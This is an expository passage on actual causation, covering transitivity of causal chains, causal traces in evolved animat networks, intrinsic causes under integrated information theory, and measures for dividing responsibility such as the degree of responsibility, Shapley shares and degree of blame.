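Most everyday chains cause no trouble. A billiards player hits one ball, which hits another, which drops into a pocket, and nobody doubts that the player's shot sank it. Halpern, in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, asks what such cases have in common. He considers only but-for causes. Suppose X₁ = x₁ is a but-for cause of X₂ = x₂, which is a but-for cause of X₃ = x₃. He proves that X₁ = x₁ is then a but-for cause of X₃ = x₃ exactly when there are values x₁′, x₂′ and x₃′, with x₃′ different from x₃, such that:

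- [X₁ ← x₁′] X₂ = x₂′
- [X₁ ← x₁′, X₂ ← x₂′] X₃ = x₃′

Some change to the first event must change the middle event in a way that changes the last event, while the first event remains changed. The boulder fails this condition because without it the hiker doesn't duck, but he still survives.

Halpern also gives two simpler conditions that together guarantee that causation passes along the chain:

1. For every possible value of the middle variable, some value of the first variable produces it.
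2. The middle variable lies on every path from the first variable to the last.

In one of his examples, a student's A+ gets her into Cornell, and going to Cornell makes her move to Ithaca. Her A+ caused the move if, for each possible university, some grade would lead her there, and if her grade can affect where she lives only through which university accepts her. The dog bite fails the first condition, since the terrorist presses the button whether or not the dog bites. The boulder fails the second, because it threatens the hiker directly as well as making him duck.

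Feedback control often fails the second condition too. Hot weather warms the body, which triggers a response that returns it to normal, but we wouldn't say the hot weather caused the normal temperature. The heat's effects along different paths cancel out. *Why so? or Why no?* (2009), which uses causation to explain database query results, reaches the related conclusion that its definition of causation is transitive when the first event can affect the last only through the middle one.

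These conditions rarely guarantee anything about a backtracked chain. Some links in the Albantakis account, such as one of two active inputs to an OR gate, are not but-for causes. The pooled state also leaves out elements that could carry influence. In the boulder example, the first pool contains only the hiker's ducking, but the chain fails because of a path through Near, which is outside the pool. Treating the whole pool as the middle variable doesn't help much. The four elements in the time-15 example have sixteen joint states, and a single earlier on-off element could produce at most two of them.

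Juel and colleagues say that they did not address transitivity and that their method would need refinement to settle whether causes of causes are causes. For now, an analyst should treat the elements in the trace as candidate causes. To test one, the analyst can change it and rerun the system from that time, including the environment if the agent's movements affect what it senses. If the action changes, the candidate is a but-for cause. If it doesn't, the analyst can look for another path, hold the states along it at their actual values and rerun the test, and should then report which states were held.

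Even a chain that passes the but-for test may be too long to be useful. Suppose a lit match sets fire to a cask of rum and burns a ship, and the loss ruins an insurance executive, who kills himself. The law doesn't hold people responsible for consequences this remote. *Graded Causation and Defaults* uses such a chain to argue that causation can weaken along the chain, depending on how much else has to go wrong. The financial loss needs fewer unusual conditions than the match does to lead to the suicide. An analyst can apply this idea to a trace by counting the unusual states each early candidate needed to produce the outcome.

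### Sequences of actions

Sometimes the record of a system is a list of actions rather than a series of states. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) builds on a definition by Khan and Yves Lespérance for such records. In that definition, the primary cause is the action that made the effect true, after which the effect stayed true. One then works backwards to find indirect causes, which are earlier actions that made the primary cause possible or helped it have its effect.

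In one example, a power plant's cooling system fails, someone repairs it, and it fails again. The second failure is the primary cause of the system being down. The repair is an indirect cause, because the system couldn't have failed again while it was still down. The first failure is also an indirect cause, because without it there would have been nothing to repair.

The first failure is a poor explanation of why the system is down now. If neither it nor the repair had happened, the second failure would still have brought the system down. The method counts the first failure as a cause only because removing it alone makes the recorded repair impossible. An analyst who uses this method should therefore check whether an indirect cause helped produce the effect or only made the recorded sequence possible.

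### Continuous change

Khan and colleagues contribute a definition of actual causation for hybrid systems, in which actions happen at particular moments but quantities such as temperature change continuously between them. In their example, the core of a power plant heats by 35 degrees per second if a pipe has ruptured, 55 if the cooling system has failed, and 100 if both have happened. The effect to explain is the core reaching 1,000 degrees.

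| Time (seconds) | Action | Core temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Pipe ruptures | −50 |
| 15 | Cooling system fails | 300 |
| 20 | Someone measures the radiation | 800 |
| 26 | Someone fixes the pipe | 1,400 |

The core reaches 1,000 degrees at 22 seconds. The last action before that is measuring the radiation, which has no effect on the temperature. Khan and colleagues instead look for the condition driving the temperature when it crosses the threshold, which is the combination of both faults. The cooling failure brought about this condition, so it is the primary cause.

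Khan and colleagues prove that an effect never has more than one primary cause, but naming a single cause can be misleading. After 26 seconds, the core would have been at 685 degrees without the cooling failure and at 555 without the rupture, so both faults were needed for it to reach 1,000 degrees. The cooling failure is the primary cause only because it came second. This identifies what started the final rise in temperature, but not what would have prevented the core from reaching 1,000 degrees. Khan and colleagues leave indirect causes in hybrid systems for future work. Their definition also gives no primary cause if the condition driving the change was already present when the record began.

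To connect their definition with the but-for test, Khan and colleagues replace the primary cause with an action that does nothing. If the effect still occurs and has a new primary cause, they replace that too, and so on. In a hybrid system, the backup can come before the primary cause. Suppose nobody had fixed the pipe and the record ran to 40 seconds. Without the cooling failure, the earlier rupture alone would have brought the core to 1,000 degrees at 35 seconds, so the procedure would also replace the rupture. Khan and colleagues prove that after these replacements, the effect disappears or the remaining sequence becomes impossible, unless a driving condition was present from the start. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove their definition correct, because a definition that simply called the last real action the cause would pass the same test.

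Fatemi and Gowda handle continuous change differently, by testing whether an event raises the lowest probability that the outcome could have under any future course of action. This gives the right answer for the boulder. Its fall lowers the hiker's guaranteed chance of survival, since he might not duck, so the fall doesn't count as a cause of his survival. But the test has trouble with an automatic backup. In the inverter circuit, C is certain to come on whatever A does, so A = 1 can't raise C's probability. If the backup is a person who may decide not to act, the first assassin's shot does raise the lowest probability of death. The result therefore depends on whether the analyst treats the backup as a mechanism or as a choice.

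### Signs of a bad trace

A trace stops being informative once it spreads to every element. If each element's cause contains three others, the trace can grow from one element to three, then to nine, and soon cover a small network. Before that point in time, it shows little more than that the system's earlier state led to its later one. To detect this, one can trace a different outcome from the same run, such as the state of another motor. If the two traces are the same before a certain time, the part before that time doesn't explain either outcome in particular.

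The strengths in the trace may still distinguish the elements, but they partly reflect how many connections each has. In the 2020 study, Albantakis and colleagues traced an animat's move to the left through 72 logic gates back to the start of the trial. Strength peaked at a few gates that pass signals between parts of the network. Each of these gates feeds many others, so it contributes to many causes at the next step. That makes them good places to look for bottlenecks, but a gate's high total strength doesn't prove that changing that gate would have changed the move.

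If a trace ends only because it has reached the step limit, the analyst has not found an origin, but can extend the limit to see whether new elements appear. In the system with an OR gate and an AND gate, starting with OR on and AND off, each gate's state is the cause of its own next state, so backtracking gives the same result at every step, however far back the analyst goes.

A trace that changes with the length of the time step is also a warning sign. The 72-gate animat behaves exactly like a simpler one with two sensors, three hidden elements and two motors, where each update takes as long as four gate updates. Albantakis and colleagues analyzed the same move at both scales.

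| Occurrence | Strength of its cause, one gate update (bits) | Strength of its cause, one large update (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Left motor on | 2.0 | 1.30 |
| Right motor off | 0.415 | 0.25 |
| Both together | No joint cause | 0.35 |

They conclude that the move as a whole has a causal explanation at the larger scale that doesn't exist at the smaller one. But the smaller-scale analysis covers one gate update, while the larger-scale analysis covers four. The two motors' output gates share no direct inputs, but the motors share inputs further back. A smaller-scale calculation across four gate updates should therefore also find a joint cause, so the difference may come from the length of the step rather than the scale of the elements.

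In this case the two scales agree fairly well on where to look for causes. After an initial stretch, the peaks in the gate-level trace fall on the output gates of the three hidden elements once every four updates, which matches the larger time step. If a finer trace ran through different elements, the analyst would need to check the hardware to see how long each element takes to affect the next.

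## Telling internal causes from external ones

Researchers use "intrinsic cause" in at least three senses, and the same event can be intrinsic in one sense but not in another. We therefore can't tell whether the environment caused an action or the agent caused it from within just from whether a trace through the agent's network soon reaches its sensors or stays among its hidden elements for many steps.

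### Three senses of "intrinsic"

In the simplest sense, an internal cause is an event inside a boundary the analyst draws. Juel and colleagues count an animat's hidden elements as internal and its sensors as external, because the environment sets the sensors.

In integrated information theory, the boundary between internal and external causes is supposed to follow from the mechanism. A quantity called Φ measures how far a system's elements constrain one another as a whole. To calculate it, the analyst divides the system where the division makes the least difference and measures that difference. If one part sends signals to the rest but receives none, Φ is zero. A set of elements with a higher Φ than any overlapping set counts as an entity that exists for itself, and a cause is intrinsic if it lies inside such an entity.

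In *A quantitative account of agents and their actions*, Albantakis compares two animats that both score 100% on the same block-catching task but differ in Φ. In one, elements feed back only to themselves, and Φ is zero. In the other, there is feedback between elements, and Φ averages 0.11.

The third sense comes from Janzing and colleagues, in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*. For them, a variable's intrinsic contribution is what it adds beyond what it inherits from its own causes. Each variable Xⱼ gets an independent noise term Nⱼ for whatever it adds, so the outcome depends only on the noise terms:

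Xₙ = F(N₁, …, Nₙ)

The contribution of Xⱼ is how much learning Nⱼ reduces uncertainty about Xₙ, averaged over the orders in which someone could learn the terms. The measure of uncertainty can be entropy or variance.

Janzing and colleagues' main example is a railway where a delay to train A delays train B, which delays train C. Suppose each train passes on its whole delay and adds an independent one, and the variances of the added delays are 9, 4 and 1. The variance of C's delay is then 14. Fixing B's arrival time would remove 13 of this, but B's intrinsic contribution is 4, because the other 9 comes from A. If the analyst leaves A out of the model, B's contribution rises to 13. Janzing and colleagues accept this dependence on the model, since someone who doesn't know the original source will attribute the delay to the train that passed it on.

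A cause can be strong without being intrinsic in any of these senses. Suppose a motor comes on only when ten sensors are all on, and each sensor detects whether there is a block above it. When the motor comes on, its cause is the state of all ten sensors, with a strength of log₂(1,024) = 10 bits. But the sensors are outside the agent's internal network, the circuit has no feedback and so its Φ is zero, and the sensors add nothing to what they receive from the blocks.

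The senses also conflict for the animats. They have no noise, so if an animat starts every trial in the same state, the blocks it meets fully determine what its hidden elements do. By Janzing's measure, the hidden elements then contribute nothing, even when they make up most of an action's direct cause.

### The block-catching experiment

Juel and colleagues wanted to know whether the actions of agents that need more memory are caused more from within the agent. They evolved animats in a grid 35 units wide and 16 high, with its left and right edges joined. In each trial, one block falls diagonally to the left or right. The animat moves along the bottom. It is three units wide, with a sensor at each end and a one-unit gap between them. A sensor is on whenever a block is directly above it, at any height. The animat catches the block if the two overlap when the block lands.

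There were three conditions:

| Condition | Sensors | Blocks to catch (width) | Blocks to avoid (width) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| One sensor | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Hard task | 2 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 |

An animat needs some memory in every condition, because a single reading doesn't reveal which way a block is moving. With one sensor or on the hard task, it must also combine readings over several steps to work out the block's size.

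Juel and colleagues evolved 50 populations in each condition for 30,000 generations. Each population started as 100 animats with random genomes. In every generation, the algorithm scored the animats by the share of blocks they handled correctly, drew 100 new ones, strongly favoring high scorers, and mutated their genomes. In the baseline, 49 populations reached at least 80% fitness, compared with 48 on the hard task and only 11 with one sensor. The main results for one sensor come from those 11.

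Juel and colleagues found the direct causes of what the motors did for every distinct transition in an animat's trials. They recorded the total strength of these causes, the number of elements in them, and the share of the strength from hidden elements. They then traced the causes back and measured how long each trace lasted and how many different patterns of elements it passed through. They treated a difference between conditions as significant if the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap.

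The table compares the two more demanding conditions with the baseline.

| Measure | One sensor | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Direct causes: strength from hidden elements | Higher | Lower |
| Direct causes: internal share | Higher | Similar |
| Direct causes: number of elements | Fewer | More |
| Traced back: strength from hidden elements | Higher | Higher |
| Traced back: internal share | Higher | Not higher |
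| Traced back: length and variety of the trace | Greater | Greater |

Juel and colleagues had predicted that hidden elements would contribute more than in the baseline in both demanding conditions, one with a single sensor and the other with a hard task. Among direct causes, hidden elements did contribute more with one sensor, but they contributed less on the hard task. There, they contributed more only when the researchers traced the causes further back. Even then, the internal share was no higher, because the sensors' contribution had grown too.

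They suggest that an animat with one sensor has to use memory to make up for the missing one, and that the hard task spreads the causes over more sensors and hidden elements because it requires the animat to choose the same few movements in many more contexts. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. The experiment does show that the causes of the motors' states differed between conditions while the density of connections to the motors hardly did, so looking at the wiring alone would have missed the difference.

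### Problems with the internal share

The internal share depends on dividing each cause's strength equally among its elements. In the earlier example of an animat moving right, this gives the hidden elements 1.26 of the 2.25 bits, or 56%. Averaging the three causes' internal shares instead gives 61%.

Neither figure measures what the hidden elements did by themselves. Juel and colleagues say they did not recalculate strengths for the parts of a cause, because the parts are not actual causes. For example, if the inputs of an equality gate were a sensor and a hidden element, each would get half a bit, although neither has any effect by itself.

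The internal share can also change even if the animat's behaviour stays the same. Suppose a motor turns on when a sensor and a hidden element are both on, so the internal share is a half. If the hidden element is replaced with two copies that always receive the same signal, and both must be on, the animat behaves as before but its internal share rises to two-thirds.

Counting elements may also favour the one-sensor condition. Those animats have up to four hidden elements and one sensor, so elements picked at random would be 80% internal, compared with 67% for animats with two sensors. Causes aren't picked at random, so this doesn't explain the result away, but a fair comparison would need to correct for it. The longer traces are better evidence of internal memory because they don't depend on how the strengths are divided. But in the one-sensor condition they still come from a selected group,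 and Juel and colleagues found that selecting the fittest animats affected every traced measure.

A safer approach would be to leave each cause whole and report whether it contains only sensors, only hidden elements, or both. For a mixed cause, the analyst can rerun the step with the sensors changed and the hidden elements held at their actual values, and then do the reverse. If each change alone alters the action, the action depended on both, and the mechanism doesn't determine how to split the credit between them.

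### The whole agent or its small parts

Even if a cause lies inside the agent, it may be wrong to say that the agent caused the action. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, distinguish two ways of explaining the agent away. One is to describe the whole agent at a smaller scale, for example as atoms, and say that the atoms cause the action. The other is to keep the scale but attribute the action to a single part, such as one group of neurons.

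The argument for the smallest scale is usually associated with the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. If the small parts are enough to determine everything that happens next, and they also determine the large-scale state, then the large-scale state adds no causal influence of its own.

Albantakis and colleagues challenge this argument in *A macro agent and its actions* with their 72-gate animat. In its simpler, larger-scale version, each hidden element takes its state from one output gate. For one state of the three hidden elements, which contain 43 gates, they calculated Φ at both scales:

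| Scale | Elements | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Gates | 43 | 0.032 |
| Larger elements | 3 | 0.213 |

Both calculations cut the same wire, so the larger elements couldn't have an advantage from a weak connection hidden inside them. At the small scale, the cut affected only the two gates it separated, but at the large scale it also changed how two of the elements constrained the third. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that the three larger elements are more autonomous than the gates that make them up.

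The comparison changes both the time step and the size of the elements, as with the joint cause of the animat's movement. Albantakis and colleagues attribute the higher Φ partly to constraints that last over several steps, so it isn't clear how much of the increase would remain if they analyzed the gates over the same length of time.

In *Causal reductionism and causal structures*, Grasso and colleagues (2021) argue that people who think small parts do all the causing have confused causation with prediction. They imagine a frog that jumps on bugs to its left or right and leaps over a large "super-bug" that would eat it. The frog has one neuron for each side, and a super-bug makes both fire, which together produce the leap. They compare this frog with two simpler frogs sitting side by side, one with only the left neuron and one with only the right. A super-bug also makes both of these neurons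 fire, and both frogs escape by luck. Grasso and colleagues argue that an account of one neuron at a time would be the same in both cases, although only the first frog has a mechanism for detecting super-bugs.

Sánchez-Cañizares (2023), in *Integrated Information is not Causation*, replies that any sensible reductionist includes the neurons' actual interactions, which differ between one frog with two neurons and two frogs with one each. This seems right. The frog example, like the equality gate, is a good reason to include joint causes, but a joint cause made of two neurons is still a cause at the scale of neurons, because acting together doesn't make the elements larger.

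Kim's argument isn't decisive for the animat either. Setting one of the larger elements to 1 means setting its output gate to 1 at the right moment, so the large-scale and small-scale descriptions refer to the same intervention. They aren't competing explanations, and we can choose the scale based on which changes we can make and want to know about. Large-scale elements can therefore be causes without having any causal power that the gates lack.

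### The argument that only what exists can cause

Tononi and colleagues want more than this. They argue that when someone decides to raise a hand, the decision causes the movement and the neurons don't. Their argument runs as follows:

1. My experience exists for itself, and I can't doubt this, because doubting is an experience too.
2. For something to exist physically, it must have cause–effect power, meaning that other things can affect it and it can affect them.
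3. The physical basis of an experience must have the essential properties of experience in causal form. A set of elements with a maximum of Φ meets this requirement.
4. By the principle of maximal existence, overlapping candidates can't all exist. Otherwise the same elements would supply their causal power to several entities "for free".
5. So when I am conscious, the entity that is my experience exists, and the neurons that one would examine to identify it do not exist as well.
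6. Only what exists can cause, so my decision causes my action, and my neurons do not.

Kim and Tononi's group both deny that an event can have two complete causes at different levels. Kim's argument attributes the effect to the small parts rather than the decision, while Tononi and colleagues attribute it to the decision instead.

They predict where the chain of causes begins in two cases in which a person's hand goes up. If the person raises it to ask a question, the chain should begin in the part of the brain that supports the decision, so the cause is intrinsic. If neurons in the spinal cord happen to fire during dreamless sleep, the chain should begin among many tiny entities, so the cause is extrinsic. These are predictions because their method for following causes through many transitions is still in development.

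A rock that rolls downhill and crushes an empty car is an extrinsic cause too. Neither the rock nor the car exists for itself, so in the strict sense this is "dust causing dust". Tononi and colleagues still think it is fine to say that the rock caused the damage, but they are stricter about computers. They describe a system of four logic gates with a positive Φ and a computer of 117 gates that reproduces its behaviour exactly. The computer as a whole has a Φ of zero, so they conclude that it does not genuinely cause anything, and that current digital computers can't be responsible for what they do.

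They also expect causal strength to rise with consciousness, since similar principles define the measures of both. This can't be a general rule, because the motor with ten sensors has a cause with a strength of 10 bits but a Φ of zero.

### Objections and replies

Whether a cause counts as internal depends on where the analyst draws the agent's boundary. If Juel and colleagues had counted the sensors as part of the agent's interior, every direct cause would have been internal. They acknowledge that they defined the agent in advance and that a fuller account of agency would have to find the agent's borders.

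Integrated information theory offers a way to tell internal causes from external ones. In the 72-gate animat, the three hidden elements form the integrated core, so the sensors and motors technically belong to the environment. But Albantakis and colleagues could not search every grouping of the gates, and they allow that a smaller set, or a grouping of intermediate size, might have a higher Φ. Sánchez-Cañizares adds that the analyst must still choose which candidate systems to consider and justify privileging one scale.

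Biologists have proposed other boundaries. Potter and Mitchell start with the physical barrier, such as a cell membrane, that lets an organism keep itself out of equilibrium with its surroundings. In *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, Farnsworth (2018) requires both a self-maintaining organization and an internal goal, and says only organisms have shown both so far. These tests leave the analyst less freedom, but they exclude the animats, which do nothing to maintain themselves.

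**Every internal state has earlier external causes.** The current state of an animat's hidden elements depends on its starting state and earlier sensor readings, and evolution produced its wiring. In Janzing's sense, an element without noise makes no intrinsic contribution, because it only passes on what it inherits. In the boundary sense, an event inside the agent still counts as intrinsic, whatever caused it.

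Potter and Mitchell reply that organisms are constantly active, and that outside events adjust this activity without determining the result. They cite brain-imaging research in which a task typically changed activity in the relevant areas by only 1–2% of the background level. This is good evidence that the current stimulus doesn't determine behaviour by itself, but the background activity could still have outside causes. Potter and Mitchell also require some indeterminacy at small scales, which the animats lack.

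Tononi and colleagues reply that a decision can be free even if someone could have predicted it. On their view, freedom is being conscious of alternatives and choosing between them for reasons, so it isn't surprising that a person with the same reasons would choose the same way again. But they also say that if determinism were true, nothing could have gone differently, and they rely on indeterminism to keep the distant future open. Their reply therefore gives more support to the claim that the decision was a cause than to the claim that the person is ultimately responsible for becoming someone who would make it.

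The simplest way to tell internal causes from external ones in an artificial agent is to state a time window. An analyst can fix the agent's internal state five steps before an action, vary the sensor readings after that point, and see whether the action changes. If it doesn't, the internal state at the start of the window determined the action, wherever that state came from.

The claims about existence are contested. Sánchez-Cañizares points out that one can calculate Φ from basic units and their interactions, so a reductionist can accept every value of Φ as a description of what the units do, with no causal power of its own. He also thinks the theory is circular, because it defines information and causation in terms of each other. He proposes instead that an Aristotelian "form" at each level selects how the level below behaves, which is at least as hard to test.

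Step 4 seems to be the weakest point in Tononi and colleagues' argument. By step 2, things exist physically if they can affect other things and be affected by them, and experimenters routinely show that neurons can do both. Only the rule that overlapping entities can't coexist excludes neurons. Tononi and colleagues reply that neurons exist relative to an observer who manipulates them, but not for themselves. This turns "only what exists can cause" into a claim about conscious causes alone, and someone who thinks that existing for an observer is enough to be a cause has no reason to accept it. Tononi and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on the theory, which still has to pass conceptual and experimental tests.

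### Which results stand without the theory of consciousness

Janzing's measure has no connection with consciousness. To find the animats' causes and traces, an analyst needs only a causal model, a boundary and the rules for finding actual causes, and can accept those rules as a useful method without accepting the theory behind them, integrated information theory. The values of Φ are also facts about the wiring, in the sense that anyone who uses the same formula will get them. The theory is needed to infer that a system with high Φ is an entity that exists for itself, and from there that nothing else truly causes anything.

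Such measures can still help compare agents. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, evolved agents with different internal structures to solve the same navigation task. This helped separate measures that reflect the task from those that reflect how an agent works inside.

Tononi and colleagues propose comparing four ways of producing the same hand movement in people: a tap on a tendon, a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex, a spontaneous urge, and a considered choice of which charity to donate to. They predict that the causes will trace back to the main integrated region of the brain only for the urge and the choice, and that the causal account will be stronger for the choice. If they are right, deliberate actions have a different causal origin from reflexes, which would matter on any theory. But the result couldn't establish whether the neurons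 in that region exist alongside the decision, because they agree that a good enough model of the neurons would predict the same movements.

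## Dividing responsibility among many causes

When many people or components help bring about an outcome, a list of causes doesn't show how much each contributed. Suppose 11 committee members vote simultaneously on a proposal, which passes if at least six support it. In a causal model, the committee is a majority gate with 11 on-off inputs. The table lists what caused the proposal to pass in four different voting results.

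| Result | Original HP definition | Modified HP definition | Albantakis account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | Each of the 6 votes for it | Each of the 6 votes for it | All 6 votes together |
| 8–3 | Each of the 8 votes for it | Every set of 3 (56 sets) | One set of 6, undetermined among 28 |
| 10–1 | Each of the 10 votes for it | Every set of 5 (252 sets) | One set of 6, undetermined among 210 |
| 11–0 | Each of the 11 votes | Every set of 6 (462 sets) | One set of 6, undetermined among 462 |

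Under the original definition, the analyst may suppose that enough other supporters had voted against the proposal to make the result 6–5, so every vote for it is a cause. Under the modified definition, a cause is a set of votes just large enough that reversing them would have defeated the proposal. Under the Albantakis account, the cause is always six votes, the fewest that guarantee the proposal passes, and its strength is 1 bit because the proposal passes in half of all possible combinations of votes.

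Under the modified definition, the size of a cause varies with the result, even though the rule always requires six votes. Albantakis and colleagues object to this, but the size is informative because it is the number of voters who would have had to vote differently to change the result.

### Whether an undetermined cause is an answer

When the vote is 11–0, both methods yield the same 462 sets of six voters. Under the modified definition, every set is a cause. Under the Albantakis account, exactly one set is the cause, and the mechanism does not determine which one. Albantakis and colleagues defend this by objecting to double counting, since each voter would belong to 252 causes if every set were a cause.

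The number 252 is a less serious problem than it sounds, because each voter also belongs to 252 of the sets among which the Albantakis account leaves the cause undetermined. The two methods' counts match at every result, with each supporter in 1 set at 6–5, 21 at 8–3 and 126 at 10–1. These sets are overlapping descriptions of one mechanism, and belonging to many of them multiplies a voter's causal power only if the analyst adds them up.

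The problem with the undetermined answer is that it implies six members were part of the cause and five were not, but it doesn't settle whether any particular member was. Ann, one of the 11, belongs to 252 of the 462 sets, or 6 in every 11. This fraction isn't the probability that her vote was part of the cause, because there is no hidden fact for her to be uncertain about.

An engineer can learn from this answer that six votes were enough, that any six would have done, and that nothing in the mechanism favours one set over another. But it barely addresses responsibility, because every member can say that nothing shows they were involved. The modified definition is more useful here because it makes each of the 11 part of a cause. An analyst who prefers the Albantakis account can instead report the effects, which are not in doubt. Each vote raised the probability of passing from 50% to 62%,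 an effect of 0.32 bits.

Checking how the votes were counted may identify a cause that otherwise seems undetermined. Suppose a clerk reads the ballots one at a time and stops after finding six in favour. If all 11 ballots are in favour, the clerk never reads the last five. If the model has a variable for whether the clerk counted each ballot, then under the Albantakis account the six counted ballots are the cause. Under the modified definition, each of the six votes is a cause by itself, for the same reason that Suzy's throw is. With the last five ballots held uncounted, as they actually were, changing any one of the six leaves only five votes in favour.

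### The degree of responsibility

The original definition counts each supporter's vote as a cause at both 6–5 and 11–0, although a single vote mattered much more at 6–5. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure the difference with a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

An event's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the fewest changes to other variables that would make the outcome depend on the event. An event that isn't a cause has a degree of 0. If an 11-person majority vote ends 6–5, the result already depends on each supporter, so k = 0 and each supporter's degree is 1. At 8–3, two other supporters would have to switch first, so the degree is 1/3. At 10–1 it is 1/5, and at 11–0 it is 1/6. With the modified definition, the degree is one divided by the size of the smallest cause that includes the vote, which gives the same four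 figures.

The degree can also measure how well a system tolerates faults. If a machine needs only one of three components to run and all three are working, each has a degree of 1/3, and the machine can keep running if any two fail. A component with a degree of 1 is a single point of failure. Chockler and Halpern describe using the degree to check programs, where many states with low degrees suggest that the specification is incomplete or the program has redundant states.

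The degree of responsibility, like the causes themselves, depends on the model. When the clerk stops counting at six, the degree rises from 1/6 to 1 for each counted vote and falls to 0 for each uncounted vote, although all 11 members did the same thing. The counted votes get a degree of 1 only if the analyst allows a situation in which the clerk leaves ballots unread that could have settled the result. If the analyst rules that out as unreasonable, their degree returns to 1/6. Chockler and Halpern find the same ambiguity in the rock-throwing case. Suzy's degree is 1 if the analyst may suppose that Billy's accurate rock misses for no reason, and 1/2 if not.

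### Sharing out a fixed total

The degrees of responsibility for one outcome don't have to add up to 1. In the 6–5 vote, each of the six supporters has a degree of 1. The Shapley value, from game theory, instead divides a fixed total among them. For each possible order of the supporters, the analyst switches their votes one at a time until the proposal fails. The person whose switch defeats it is pivotal for that order, and each person's share is the fraction of orders in which they are pivotal.

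| Result | Degree of responsibility of each supporter | Sum of the degrees | Shapley share of each supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 1 | 6 | 1/6 |
| 8–3 | 1/3 | 2.67 | 1/8 |
| 10–1 | 1/5 | 2 | 1/10 |
| 11–0 | 1/6 | 1.83 | 1/11 |
| 501–500 | 1 | 501 | 1/501 |
| 1,001–0 | 1/501 | 2.00 | 1/1,001 |

The Shapley shares don't depend on the dispute over which sets of votes are causes. If the analyst instead adds supporters one at a time until the proposal passes, the pivotal voter in each order is also pivotal in the reverse order under the first procedure, so the shares over all orders are the same.

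The methods treat the joint cause in the 6–5 vote differently. Each of the six majority voters has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/6. The Albantakis account gives the six votes a joint strength of 1 bit and provides no way to divide it. The first two figures are consistent because each of the six could have stopped the proposal alone and each was one of six equal contributors. If the committee has to pay compensation, the shares must add up to the whole bill, so the Shapley value is the better choice. If the question is who could have prevented the decision, the figures need not add up to 1.

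Causes that contribute unequally can have the same degree of responsibility. Suppose the chair has five votes, the other ten members have one each, and a proposal needs eight of the 15 votes to pass. Everyone supports it. For the chair's vote to be decisive, three ordinary members would have to switch first. For an ordinary member's vote to be decisive, the chair and two other members would have to switch first. Both cases require three changes, so the chair and every ordinary member have a degree of responsibility of 1/4.

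| | Chair | Each ordinary member |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the votes | 33% | 6.7% |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Shapley share | 45% | 5.5% |
| Effect in the Albantakis account | 0.92 bits | 0.10 bits |

The degree of responsibility doesn't reflect the chair's extra power because it depends only on the easiest way of making each vote decisive, not on how many other ways there are. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) makes this criticism with a smaller example, in which either players 1 and 3 or players 2 and 3 can together be responsible for an outcome. All three players have a degree of 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both coalitions. The Shapley value gives player 3 two-thirds of the responsibility and each of the others a sixth. The paper notes that the degree has the advantage of allowing comparisons between models, whereas the Shapley value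 compares the players within one model.

### When responsibility becomes too diluted

The degree of responsibility falls as the margin of victory widens, but not because of group size alone. Each supporter has a degree of 1 in a vote of 501 to 500, just as in a vote of 6 to 5, but only 1/501 in a unanimous vote of 1,001 people. The Shapley share falls as the number of supporters grows, however close the vote is.

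Treating a small share of responsibility as an excuse can let everyone escape liability. Suppose a regulator punishes every committee member whose Shapley share of a harmful decision is at least 10%. If ten of eleven members support the decision, each has a 10% share and all ten are liable. If the last member also gives in, each share falls to 9.1% and nobody is liable, although the harm is the same. If the regulator used the degree of responsibility instead, organizers could still help supporters escape liability by recruiting more of them than they needed.

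One remedy is to judge the group as well as its members. In the Albantakis account, the effect of a single vote falls from 0.32 bits in a committee of 11 to 0.036 bits in a body of 1,001, but the strength of a minimally sufficient set stays at 1 bit. Another remedy is to deny that sharing responsibility reduces each person's responsibility. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argues that several people can each be fully, though not solely, responsible for what they did together. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, point out that this is often how the law works, since courts don't shorten a murderer's sentence merely because there were other murderers.

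### Blame as expected responsibility

The degree of responsibility depends on how everyone else voted, which Ann may not have known. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected to bear, given what they knew before acting:

degree of blame = Σ (probability of a situation × degree of responsibility in that situation)

The sum covers every situation the agent considered possible. These situations may differ in the facts, such as how the others will vote, or in how the world works, such as whether a drug has a dangerous side effect.

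Suppose Ann thinks each of the other ten members is equally likely to vote either way. If she supports the proposal, her degree of blame for its passing is 0.40, whether the result is 6–5 or 11–0. If she is instead certain that all the others will support it, her blame is only 1/6. As the number of voters grows, her blame falls more slowly than her responsibility for a unanimous result. With 1,000 other voters who are equally hard to predict, her blame is still about 0.09, more than 40 times her responsibility of 1/501.

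An agent's degree of blame can differ from their degree of responsibility. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thinks he is as likely as the others to have it, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

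The degree of blame depends heavily on what the analyst assumes the agent knew. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effect has no blame for a death it causes if he is judged by what he believed. But if the side effect was well documented and he should have checked the patient's blood pressure, his blame is high when judged by what he should have known. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have used what the agent knew beforehand, what they should have known, and what they knew afterwards. The formula doesn't determine which of these to use, so the analyst should state which one they used.

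### How people judge members of a group

Psychologists have compared these measures with people's judgements about teams. In a team of four, for example, each member might pass or fail a task. If the team needs only one pass to win, each member who passed has a degree of responsibility of 1 when only one did, 1/2 when two did and 1/4 when all four did. If the team needs all four to pass, each member has a degree of 1 for a win. When such a team loses, a member who was the only one to fail has a degree of 1, but if all four failed, each has a degree of 1/4.

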